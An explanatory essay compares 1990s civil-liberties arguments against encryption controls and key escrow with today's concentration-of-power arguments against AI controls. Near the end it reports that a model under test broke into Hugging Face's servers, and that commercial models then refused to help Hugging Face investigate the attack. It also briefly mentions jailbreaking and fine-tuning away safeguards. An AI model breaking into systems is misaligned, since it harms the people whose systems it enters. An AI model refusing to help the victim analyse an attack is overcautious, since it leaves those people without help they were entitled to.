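# Civil-liberties objections to AI controls: from privacy to concentration of power

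## Limits on encryption in the 1990s and limits on AI now

Civil-liberties objections to AI controls are arguments that governments endanger individual freedom when they restrict artificial intelligence. AI controls are legal limits on who may develop, release, obtain or use an AI model, and powers to suspend one. The objections have a precedent in the "crypto wars", the disputes over government limits on strong encryption that peaked in the 1990s. Civil libertarians then argued mainly that the limits exposed private conversations and endangered dissidents. Many opponents of AI controls now argue that restrictions will leave powerful AI in the hands of a few firms and governments.

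### Encryption and the export rules

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The scrambling procedure can be public because only the key, a string of bits, has to be secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a briefing for the US Congress last updated in January 2001, put the usual key length at 40 to 128 bits. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

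For much of the decade, American export policy centered on 40-bit and 56-bit keys, and the 40-bit keys were far easier to break. *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann* (1993), given to a House subcommittee, describes a machine that Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research had designed but not built. It would cost $1 million and try every 56-bit key of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard cipher, in seven hours. At the same speed, trying every 40-bit key would take less than half a second.

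Older encryption systems used a single key to scramble and unscramble messages, so the two parties first had to exchange it over a safe channel. Governments could afford couriers with satchels handcuffed to their wrists, as Zimmermann put it, but ordinary people could not. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the late 1970s, removed the need for this exchange. Each person has two related keys, one published and one kept secret. Anyone can use the published key to scramble a message to that person, but only the secret key can unscramble it, and knowing the published key does not help anyone work out the secret one. Zimmermann's program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), brought public-key cryptography to personal computers in June 1991, free of charge.

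No American law forbade the use of strong encryption within the country, but the government did control exports. Until late 1996 the State Department licensed nearly all encryption exports under the Arms Export Control Act. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011) describes encryption as falling under the same laws as rocket launchers. Exporters had to register and obtain licences, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on how exports would affect national security. Courts could not review the decision to put a product on the munitions list. The State Department generally allowed the export of commercial products with 40-bit keys, and it allowed some software using the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to go to financial institutions and American-controlled subsidiaries.

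"Export" covered more than physical shipments. Blaze notes that posting free encryption software on the internet required an arms licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, disclosing technical data to a foreigner also counted as export, so a researcher who discussed new work at an American conference could break the law if foreigners were in the room.

The rules also affected what Americans could buy. According to Jarvis and Martin's history of the policy, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, manufacturers often made only a weak version for export and home use, to avoid the cost of making a separate strong version for the home market. The rules also led to a criminal investigation of Zimmermann. PGP spread abroad soon after its release, and in 1993 US Customs began investigating how it had got there. Federal prosecutors in California announced in 1996 that they would not bring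 charges, and gave no reason.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a different arrangement that would give the public strong encryption but let the police decrypt their communications. It relied on key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of a user's decryption key where the government can obtain it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the programme as voluntary. The programme centred on the Clipper chip, a tamper-resistant chip for telephones that used a cipher the NSA had designed and kept secret.

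The scheme had begun as a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992, which sat between a telephone's base and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. According to Blaze, officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, the NSA hurriedly designed a substitute, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch by agreeing to buy a large number of the new units at more than $1,000 each.

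Every Clipper chip had a serial number and its own "unit key." The government split each unit key into two shares and gave one to each of two escrow agencies. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key to encrypt the call. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the chip's serial number, the session key encrypted under the unit key, and a short checksum, all encrypted together under a "family key" common to all such devices. A chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block from the other chip.

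To listen in, agents had to intercept both the call and the block. They opened the block with the family key and read off the serial number, which they took to the two escrow agencies with proof of their authority to wiretap. Each agency returned its share of the unit key. Agents combined the shares and used the unit key to recover the session key, which decrypted the conversation. The White House stressed that the police would gain no new legal authority to wiretap.

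The meaning of "voluntary" was less clear. In questions and answers published with its announcement, the White House addressed whether the administration would use the law to restrict stronger products if this approach failed. It said it would consider the matter in a wider policy review. The FBI had already argued, in a classified 1992 report that Jarvis and Martin quote, for prohibiting any cryptography that law enforcement could not decrypt in real time. The export terms were also somewhat vague. Blaze remembers Clipper products as freely exportable, but the White House promised only case-by-case licences, which it expected to grant.

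AT&T was the only company that built a full product on the system. Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could bypass the escrow feature, though he thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, partly because it required special hardware when software could do the same job for almost nothing. The government tried again under the name "key recovery" and tied it to exports. From late 1996 a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to develop a recovery system within two years. The administration dropped that condition in 1998 and had given up on escrow by the end of the decade. Jarvis and Martin conclude that the decisive pressure came from industry, which warned that escrow would deprive American technology firms of growth abroad. They relied on roughly a dozen interviews, some with former officials who may still have been bound by secrecy rules, so their account is plausible but not conclusive.

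Most of the export controls ended soon afterwards. In January 2000, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration issued *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to private buyers, usually after a technical review, in all but seven countries, which the US government listed as supporters of terrorism. Programmers who published free source code could skip the review if they emailed the bureau the web address. Some sales to foreign governments still required a licence. By then, courts had begun to hear free-speech challenges to the licensing rules, including *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

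### Open-weight and closed models

Much of the AI debate depends on its own technical distinction, which concerns who holds a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a large model has billions of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* gives Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as examples, since users send queries and receive answers while the inner workings remain proprietary. The company that runs the service can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model.

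An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Brookings distinguishes this from fully open-source AI, whose makers also disclose information about the training data and the code that produced the weights. For most questions about control, the weights matter most because they are enough to run the model. They also allow local use, which means running a model on one's own hardware so that no provider sees the queries. Some open-weight models need specialised equipment, and others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

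Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese; Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. They generally trail the best American closed models slightly. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the leading ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

Publishing a model's weights is also permanent, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out. Users can get past the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) or by jailbreaking (wording requests so that the safeguards fail). Jailbreaking works on closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can change the model or the filters around it for every user at once.

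### Five kinds of AI control

Governments have used or proposed five main kinds of control, and a person can object to one of them without objecting to the rest.

- Duties on large developers oblige the firms that build the most powerful models to manage and disclose certain risks. Some US states have passed modest versions that mirror what the industry already does, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found, and the text of *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill published by the office of Rep. Trahan, defines "critical safety incidents" to include the theft of a model's weights.
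- Government review before release gives officials a look at a model before the public can use it. The law firm HSF Kramer describes a voluntary American version, under Executive Order 14409, that lasts up to 30 days. OpenAI had a taste of such oversight in the summer of 2026, when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and then received clearance for a broad release in July, as the Center for American Progress recounts.
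- Export controls restrict what foreigners may obtain, whether that is a model or the computing power behind it. The newest example is a Commerce Department rule on remote access to advanced chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced. It took effect on 19 November and requires licences for such chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
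- Limits on releasing weights would stop or license the publication of a model. In July 2026 Beijing was weighing export restrictions that would cover open-weight models, as Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*.
- Shutdown powers allow officials to order a developer to slow or stop a model already in use. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

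The categories overlap in practice. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and the export control had the effect of a shutdown order.

Limits on publishing weights are the least settled of the five. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which put certain closed weights under export control but did not cover published weights. President Trump rescinded the rule. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the American review scheme of 2026 reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack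 Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a sign that the Chinese government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

### What each set of rules reaches

Encryption controls covered a tool with a narrow purpose, which was to keep messages and stored files secret and to confirm who had sent a message. One competent programmer could write it. Zimmermann told Congress that he had written PGP from the open literature, and that others could have done the same and were doing so all over the world. The rules therefore affected a very wide group, from telephone companies to people who wrote code in their spare time.

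AI controls affect a general capability. The same model can draft a letter, write software or search that software for security holes, so a rule that restricts the model restricts all of these uses. Very few organisations can build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build one from scratch, according to a Just Security article. AI rules therefore fall first on a handful of developers and on the companies that sell or rent out advanced chips.

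Published weights are closer to the encryption case. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, much as Zimmermann could not recall PGP. But PGP ran on ordinary desktop computers in 1993, while some of today's open-weight models need specialised hardware that most people do not own.

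## The privacy argument against encryption controls

The civil-liberties case against key escrow and the export rules had four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have a right to converse in private.
2. Online, strong encryption is what secures that right.
3. Escrow, or encryption weak enough for the government to break, takes this security away from everyone, including people whom nobody suspects of anything.
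4. Criminals can get strong encryption anyway.
5. The controls are therefore unjustified.

This argument is pieced together from testimony, essays and magazine articles, especially those of Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, and John Perry Barlow (1994), a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who attacked the Clipper chip in the *Wired* article *Jackboots on the Infobahn*. Nobody at the time set it out in numbered steps. The conclusion also depends on a premise they mostly left unstated, that the state may not take a protection from everybody in return for a small gain against crime. Much of the quarrel with the FBI was about how small that gain would be.

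### A right to talk in private

In his 1991 essay *Why I Wrote PGP*, updated in 1999, Zimmermann argued that encryption gives people back a privacy they used to have. The Bill of Rights never mentions private conversation, and he thought the framers had seen no need to mention it, because two people who wanted privacy could then go out behind the barn, where nobody could listen without their knowledge. The telephone and email removed that physical guarantee.

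The director of the FBI also appealed to this period. In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh*, Freeh (1997) reminded the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Fourth Amendment bars only unreasonable searches and lets the police carry out lawful ones. He thought the amendment's original supporters would have been shocked if criminals could use unbreakable encryption to stop police with a valid warrant from reading what they found. According to Barlow, an earlier White House briefing paper on Clipper denied that any citizen was entitled "as a matter of right" to unbreakable commercial encryption. Barlow wondered why an administration with no plans to ban such products would deny that right.

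Eighteenth-century practice supports both men. A constable with a warrant could take a letter from a desk, but no warrant could recover what two people had said in private. Email is used for conversation but leaves a written record, so history does not settle which rule should apply to it. The privacy argument requires that people be allowed to use tools that keep a conversation secret even when the government has a lawful reason to want it. Many people accept a right to private conversation but reject this stronger claim. The first premise is more contestable than it looks, and it probably persuades most readers only when combined with the dangers discussed under the third.

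### What encryption protects online

To spy on paper mail, someone had to intercept each letter, steam it open and read it. In his 1993 testimony, Zimmermann compared this to catching fish with a hook and line. He compared email surveillance to driftnet fishing, because a computer could scan messages for keywords automatically and without detection. The labour of opening letters had protected even people who never thought about their privacy, and that protection was disappearing. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) put the cost of scanning roughly 10 billion words at one dollar.

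The law protected email less than telephone calls. The National Research Council explained that investigators could tap a telephone only for certain listed federal crimes, but could intercept email for any federal felony. The wiretap statute also kept illegally tapped calls out of court, but that rule did not apply to illegally intercepted email.

Zimmermann also thought the government's ambitions were growing. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build remote wiretapping into their switches. *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (Zimmermann, 1996) says that a year later the FBI asked for the capacity to tap 1 percent of all calls in every major American city at once. Courts were then authorising about a thousand wiretaps a year nationwide. Zimmermann reasoned that no number of judges and agents could handle so many calls, so the only plausible use was automated voice recognition. He was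 guessing at the FBI's motive, and the FBI itself said it needed the capacity to plan for the future. Congress rejected the plan.

Better laws might have addressed some of these worries without encryption. Zimmermann answered that laws and policies can change overnight, while a communications network lasts for generations. The second premise therefore depends on the judgement that legal protections are a poor substitute for encryption that users control.

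Encryption also protects people better when everyone uses it. Zimmermann asked readers to imagine that law-abiding people sent all their mail on postcards, so that anyone who used an envelope attracted suspicion. In reality, envelopes don't attract suspicion because nearly everyone uses them. He wanted people to encrypt innocent email for the same reason, as a form of solidarity with those who had something to protect. A rule that left strong encryption only to specialists would have made the people using it stand out.

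### The witnesses in Guatemala and the raids in Central Europe

The best evidence that lives could depend on encryption came from human-rights workers. In *Letters to Phil from human rights groups*, Patrick Ball (1999) described how four projects in Guatemala had used PGP while documenting atrocities. He had trained activists in all four while working for the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

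The International Center for Human Rights Research encrypted its databases, which held the names of witnesses, every night so that a death squad that attacked the office could not read them. The United Nations mission encrypted the reports that field offices sent over public telephone lines. This allowed faster reactions, which Ball thought had probably saved lives. The Catholic Church's project needed to hide even the fact that it was consulting researchers abroad. Its director, Bishop Juan José Gerardi, was murdered within days of the publication of its report in 1998, by killers who Ball thought very likely had links to the Guatemalan military. Ball argued that if the killers had learned of the research sooner, they might have struck before the report came out and killed more people.

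The same collection of letters includes three from a member of a human-rights network in Central Europe, who wrote to Zimmermann in March 1996 on condition that he remove the names. Security police in Zagreb had raided one of the network's offices the year before and seized its computers, hoping to find out who had complained about the police. The writer had spent 13 days in prison for refusing to give up the group's passphrases. In Hungary, the network was hiding a young woman from Albania who had been raped after she converted from Islam to Christianity. Two armed men broke into the office there and copied the files they thought concerned her, but the files were encrypted with PGP, so the men could not read her location. The Netherlands granted her asylum two weeks later.

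These are letters of thanks to the program's author, and nobody appears to have checked them independently. A letter from 2000 in the same collection is weaker evidence still, since it reports a brother's belief that PGP saved hundreds of fighters in the Kosovo Liberation Army, a guerrilla force at war with the Yugoslav government. The Zagreb and Hungarian cases are stronger evidence because the intruders got hold of the machines or the files and, by the writer's account, could not read them.

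The cases count most heavily against limits on exporting strong encryption, and against escrow in countries whose police raid human-rights offices. They are weaker evidence against an American escrow scheme, which would have put the keys in Washington, out of reach of the Zagreb police. But the Central European writer argued that if the United States denied people privacy, other governments would cite the precedent. He also worried that his stories might backfire, since members of Congress might not like human-rights groups evading a police investigation. His worry was reasonable, because police can't tell from an encrypted file whether it belongs to a dissident or a drug dealer.

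### How escrow reaches the innocent

An escrow scheme has to collect a key from every user because nobody knows in advance whose calls the police will want to hear. Supporters of Clipper replied that holding a key is different from using it, and that officials would retrieve a key only with legal authority. If officials followed that rule, innocent callers would not notice any loss.

Barlow compared trusting the government with one's privacy to having a Peeping Tom install one's window blinds. Both agencies that would hold the keys belonged to the executive branch, which also did the wiretapping, and one of them was the Treasury, home of the Secret Service. Zimmermann pointed out that the FBI had spied on the antiwar and civil-rights movements under its COINTELPRO programme and had tapped Martin Luther King's telephone. The legal safeguard could also change. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in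 the 1990s*, a collection of documents from the Washington privacy group EPIC, reports that a draft bill the Justice Department prepared for Congress in 1996 would have allowed access to keys without a warrant in many circumstances.

Zimmermann's deeper worry was about future officials. He told the House in 1993 that democracies occasionally elect very bad people and can normally remove them again. But with the wrong communications network, such a government could watch every move its opponents made, and "it could very well be the last government we ever elect." He proposed that policymakers ask which technologies would most help a police state, and not let the government deploy them. This test is too blunt to use by itself, since a police state would also value paved roads and a census. But applied to escrow, it shows why assurances about warrants did not persuade Zimmermann, since they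 could bind only the government that gave them.

Cryptographers added that a store of keys gives thieves and foreign spies something to steal, even if officials behave well. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998), written by eleven specialists including Blaze, examined the government's proposals. It called the costs and risks "very substantial" and put the burden of proof on the advocates of key recovery (quoted in Living Internet's *Encryption Key Recovery Systems*). The National Research Council had made a milder version of the point two years earlier, noting that escrow may lower confidentiality because its designers build in a way for an extra party to get access.

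On this evidence, the third premise holds as long as it is a claim about exposure. Escrow would have made everyone's privacy depend on the good behaviour of officials and the competence of whoever guarded the keys, though it would not have meant that officials listened to everyone.

### Whether criminals would get it anyway

White House staff told Barlow that they feared a terrorist with a nuclear weapon. He replied that anyone clever enough to steal one could probably use PGP. Evidence from criminal cases partly supported him. Denning and Baugh's *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1997) described a Dutch crime organisation that hired hackers to help it with encryption and an Italian mafia that had reportedly downloaded PGP. Export rules hindered neither group. The rules did not cover printed material, so dozens of volunteers had scanned the source code of the latest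 PGP from a book and put the program on a server in Norway.

Freeh conceded that key recovery would not catch everyone, but he argued that if the encryption built into ordinary products had a recovery feature, careless criminals would use it along with everybody else. Denning and Baugh likewise expected many criminals to rely on whatever encryption came with their software. The fourth premise is therefore true of determined criminals but doubtful for careless ones, many of whom the police catch.

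This premise is also in tension with the one about the innocent, because if anybody could download PGP, the controls deprived nobody of anything. The argument works only if strong encryption is easy for criminals to get and hard for everyone else. Part of that difference comes from effort, since a drug cartel will pay for security while someone writing to a doctor uses the program that came with the computer. The rest comes from obeying the law. Ball recalled that the Guatemalan groups insisted on using PGP legally, so someone had to bring them floppy disks from Europe. Smugglers would have ignored the licence. Controls can thus weigh most heavily on the people who respect them. This saves the argument, but it also means conceding that the controls would catch some criminals.

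### The case for the police

Freeh called strong encryption essential, but he wanted products that would let the police decrypt messages quickly when they had a court order, and he doubted that the market would supply them. Companies would pay for a spare key to their stored files, in case an employee lost the original or held it to ransom. They had no such reason to want a spare key to their telephone calls, which the police most needed to decrypt in real time. In September 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Encryption Debate*, he urged that even encryption sold inside the United States be required to include key recovery.

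He had striking examples of wiretaps preventing crimes. The FBI had used court-authorised surveillance to stop conspirators in New York who planned to bomb the United Nations building, two road tunnels and a federal office building, and who were already mixing the explosives. Surveillance had also stopped two men who meant to kidnap, molest and murder a boy. The FBI gave the National Research Council other cases, including a Chicago gang's plan to shoot down an airliner on Libya's behalf and a defence-fraud inquiry that ended in 65 convictions.

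Stored records mattered at least as much. In *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*, Litt argued for the Justice Department that police who once seized a drug dealer's notebook might now find an electronic organiser, which they could not read if strong encryption became standard. The argument is a good one, because the department was seeking only to preserve an existing search power.

There was less evidence that encryption was already defeating investigations. Freeh reported that it had frustrated 5 of the FBI's court-authorised intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. Over three years, FBI computer cases involving encryption or passwords had risen from 20 to 140, or from 2 to 7 percent of the total. He also cited Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Russia, and the encrypted laptop of a terrorist who had plotted to blow up eleven American airliners.

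Both examples were weaker than they sounded. *Hiding Crimes in Cyberspace* (Denning and Baugh, 1999) reported that investigators had decrypted the files in each case. Ames had used ordinary commercial software, and his key was his Russian code name. The terrorist, Ramzi Yousef, had kept much of the same information in unencrypted documents. Most of the investigations that Denning and Baugh heard about went ahead despite encryption, because the police got the key from the suspect, found it on a disk, guessed it or used other evidence. Dorothy Denning had long supported controls, which makes the finding more credible.

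Some cases did fail. Campus police gave up investigating a professor they suspected of trafficking in child pornography, and customs investigators could not read part of the records of a fraud that had allegedly cost at least 300 victims more than $60 million. The finding that most cases survived covers seized computers but not wiretaps, for which nobody had collected good figures, and the pair had no access to classified cases. They also warned in 1997 that the number of computer cases involving encryption was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year and that code-breakers would succeed less often as products improved. But only 12 of 299 FBI computer examinations reported between April and December 1998 involved encryption, or 4 percent, slightly below the estimate for 1996.

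The FBI never quite supplied the missing evidence. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) reported that Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted that year that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data" on the problem. By then, the default encryption that Freeh feared was arriving. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) described criminals taking advantage of encryption that was often on by default. Freeh correctly foresaw the spread of default encryption, but he did not show that it would do as much damage as he predicted.

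### The National Research Council's answer

The 1996 study was the most careful attempt to weigh the two sides. A White House official had told Barlow that he would agree with the administration if he knew what it knew, an argument that outsiders could not answer without seeing the secret material. Thirteen of the study's sixteen committee members had clearance to see it, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without it.

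The National Research Council opposed any domestic ban on making, selling or using any type of encryption. It advised against promoting escrow aggressively, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve law enforcement's worst problems. Escrow might also hold back new information services, and nobody knew how the market would respond. The committee questioned the usual opposition between privacy and security, since encryption also helps the police when it stops a spy from stealing trade secrets or an intruder from breaking into the power grid. It judged that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages, a premise that civil libertarians had mostly left unstated.

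The committee's study gave the privacy argument strong support against a ban or compulsory escrow at home, but much less support for opposing every limit on exports. The committee called the needs of the police and the intelligence agencies legitimate and accepted that encryption would impair some investigations. It wanted the government to try escrow for its own communications, and Congress to consider penalties for using encryption to commit a federal crime. It also wanted to relax export controls without abolishing them. It recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export, though Zimmermann had told Congress three years earlier that 56-bit encryption was already obsolete for serious purposes. Stronger products should go quickly to those on an approved list of companies, if the companies agreed to give access to decrypted information on a lawful request.

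### Privacy as a check on power

The dispute over encryption was about power as well as secrecy. Zimmermann wrote that the government understood the part cryptography would play in "the power relationship with its people", and he said he gave PGP away for the good of democracy. Barlow accused the United States of seeking "imperial control over cyberspace." The Central European letter-writer said that PGP protected ordinary people from those who had power and were prepared to abuse it, in a message that Zimmermann (1996) passed on to fellow activists in *PGP and Human Rights, continued*. Even the more measured National Research Council described encryption that the government could not read as a challenge to the balance of power between the government and the individual.

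In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued more generally that cryptography "rearranges power" because it determines who can do what. He was addressing colleagues who, in his view, treated their field as a set of politically neutral puzzles. The effect depends on the system in which the encryption is used. A film company that locks the decryption key inside a customer's device uses encryption to control the customer. Public-key encryption combined with a key-escrow system that the FBI and NSA can exploit empowers, in Rogaway's words, "governments, not people."

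He still thought that ordinary encryption tends to favour ordinary people. It supports free speech, needs no expensive equipment and is easy to share, and anyone can refuse to use a version with a back door. But *Cryptography and Collective Power*, Leah Rosenbloom's later review of dozens of studies, found that cryptography had both helped and hindered activists who were trying to organise.

Rogaway also explained why the argument about power was easy to miss. Officials describe privacy as a personal good and security as a collective one, so anyone who defends privacy seems to put private comfort ahead of public safety. He thought privacy was just as much a social good, because people cannot effectively organise dissent without it. He argued that very little of the FBI's surveillance under J. Edgar Hoover had to do with law enforcement, and that much of it served to neutralise movements for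 political change. If he is right, the police argument for wiretapping leaves out some of the harm it does.

In this argument, the government gains power over people by being able to read what they write, and people resist that power by keeping the encryption key to themselves. Advocates in the 1990s could therefore object to a concentration of power by showing only who could read a message, without having to show how control of an industry or a technology would develop.

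### What made the argument strong

The privacy argument concerned the rights of identifiable people. Key escrow wrongs the person who makes the call or stores the file, such as a witness in a Guatemalan database or anyone who buys the telephone.

The infringement was also direct. Once the government holds a copy of the key, the caller has lost her security against the government, whether or not any forecast about markets or rival countries comes true. Export controls were less direct, since they affected Americans partly through manufacturers that chose to sell one weak version of their products everywhere.

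Finally, the wrong could be fully remedied. If the government gives up escrow, the user is back where she would have been without it, and she needs no subsidy, licence or new regulator. Any disadvantage falls on the police, not on the person whose right was at stake. But this remedy undoes only the harm that escrow itself would do. The wiretapping capacity that Congress required in 1994 stayed in the telephone network. When Edward Snowden disclosed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, more than a decade after the government had abandoned escrow, Rogaway concluded that ordinary people still had hardly any privacy in their electronic communications.

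## The concentration-of-power argument against AI controls

A rule about who may build or publish an AI model does not, by itself, expose anybody's conversations. Opponents of such rules therefore cannot point to a copied key in a government vault, as opponents of escrow could. Many of them argue that the rules will give a few firms and officials too much power over everyone else. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

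1. Access to advanced AI confers power over others.
2. AI controls confine that access to a few firms and governments.
3. Such concentration endangers liberty, even if the firms and officials behave well.
4. That danger outweighs the harm the controls prevent.
5. The controls are therefore unjustified.

Like the privacy argument, this one is a reconstruction. Most proponents state two or three of the premises and assume the rest, and they disagree about whom to fear.

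### Firms or the state

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, gave an early and unusually full version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He attacked the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences to develop them. Howard reasoned that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny the public access to the model itself and allow only a restricted service built on it.

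Staff at the company would still have the full model. They could retrain it for any purpose and use it to build a better one, while would-be competitors waited for permission from a licensing board. Howard thought such a board could become "potentially the most powerful group in the world." Ambitious people would steal the weights, or find jobs in the companies and government departments that controlled them. Society would divide into "haves" with the full technology and "have-nots" who could use it only through limited interfaces.

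Howard feared this outcome only if AI became the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalled, he thought the rules would at worst let incumbents capture a fairly valuable market. But he also argued against rushing to regulate by citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent, and that forecast made the outcome he feared unlikely too. AI has since advanced so fast that the estimate looks far too low, which makes his warning more important and his advice to wait harder to accept.

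He also held that controls on AI would fail because anyone can copy weights, and he counted people who download stolen copies from hackers among the "haves." If copies spread that easily, controls would not confine the technology to a few people. The privacy argument had the same difficulty with PGP, and the objection can be answered the same way here, since thieves would get the model while people who obey the law would go without.

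The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has published a more cautious account by its policy analyst Jay Stanley (2025), *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*. Stanley borrowed a distinction from George Orwell, who thought that complex, expensive weapons such as tanks favour despotism while muskets favour democracy. Stanley thought ChatGPT resembled a tank when it appeared in 2022, but by 2025 he was more hopeful because more companies could build models and some useful ones ran on local machines. He thought the most urgent question was "Who will AI empower?", and his worst case was that one company or a handful would control the models everyone used.

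In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley connects centralised control with the money, chips and expertise that training requires, and with developers' secrecy. He supports the claims about power and liberty but does not address the claim that legal restrictions concentrate power.

Coin Center, a Washington group that defends cryptocurrency, worries mainly about the state. *America Should Out-Open China*, which it published in 2026, describes the dispute as being about "whether lawful technology may exist without a government-accessible chokepoint." The group is less concerned about AI firms, which it says might welcome doubts about open-weight models because those models cut into their profits. It also comes closest to asserting that concentrated power is worse than the harm controls prevent. It argues that, because people are fallible, concentrated power is more dangerous than a handful of criminal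 syndicates, and that the law should punish bad conduct rather than restrict the tools.

The disagreement affects which remedies each of them can accept. A regulator could help someone who mainly fears companies, but Coin Center sees a regulator that can switch systems off as the problem. Howard distrusts both the companies and the licensing board, though he supports rules that govern high-risk uses of AI and require their disclosure.

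### What control of a model gives its holder

The first premise is plausible only as a claim about people who control a model, and it is false as a claim about everyone who uses one. A student who uses a model to learn statistics gains a capability but no power over anybody. Full access, as Howard uses the term, means possessing the model itself, including its weights, so a subscriber to a closed model doesn't have it. Howard also goes too far when he predicts that the "have-nots" would provide little value to society, since people do useful work with models they reach through a service.

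Control of AI models gives a company power over its users in several ways, most of which Stanley describes. The company can filter what users learn, through biases too subtle for them to detect. It can shut out people it dislikes, as card companies have blocked payments to sexually oriented businesses and to journalists out of favour with officials. It can also watch its users, who type in their worries, upload their documents and treat chatbots as therapists. Stanley thinks a dominant company would have these powers even if AI stopped improving, as long as people relied on its models and had no alternative.

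Coin Center recounts an incident that shows both this power and its limits. A model that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they refused to process the commands and malicious code used in the attack. It finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The commercial models' safeguards, presumably meant to hinder attackers, had hindered the victim of an attack, but they did not stop the investigation because Hugging Face had a substitute.

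Howard was at least as worried about people outside the company, who would have to compete with it or defend themselves against it. This kind of power depends on how far ahead the company is. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that closed models have a lead of a few months in cyber capabilities, which is long enough to matter in an attack but hardly long enough to rule a society. Howard expected leads to grow, because companies with the best models can use them to build the next ones, but he conceded that no data could show how far this would go. There is good evidence that providers have power over their users, but an ever-growing lead over everyone else is still a forecast.

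The first premise also creates a problem for people who rely on it, because if control of a model confers power over others, publishing the weights gives some of that power to anyone who wants it. Howard replied that most people are not "Bad Guys" and that defenders would have the same tools. Coin Center accepts that criminals will benefit along with dissidents. Neither can then avoid the question of catastrophic misuse by saying that a model is only mathematics.

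### Liberty without interference and liberty without a master

Everyone agrees that an abusive monopolist threatens liberty, and Howard and Stanley mostly predict abuse. The third premise also covers firms and officials who behave well, so whether it is true depends on what liberty is.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous the view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have revived an older view, usually called republican, that liberty is the absence of domination. A person is dominated if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if they never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of slaves whose kindly master leaves them alone. If liberty is non-interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, and a slave becomes freer as he gets better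 at humouring his master. Many people find both conclusions absurd, since the master can still whip any of them whenever he likes.

Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices the other could make. To be free in this sense, people must have options open to them, and no one else may have the power to close, block or hide those options with little consequence to themselves. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this definition to technology companies. It argues that the owners of social media and advertising algorithms have this kind of power because they can influence what people think and do without answering to them. The provider of a closed model that people depend on is in much the same position.

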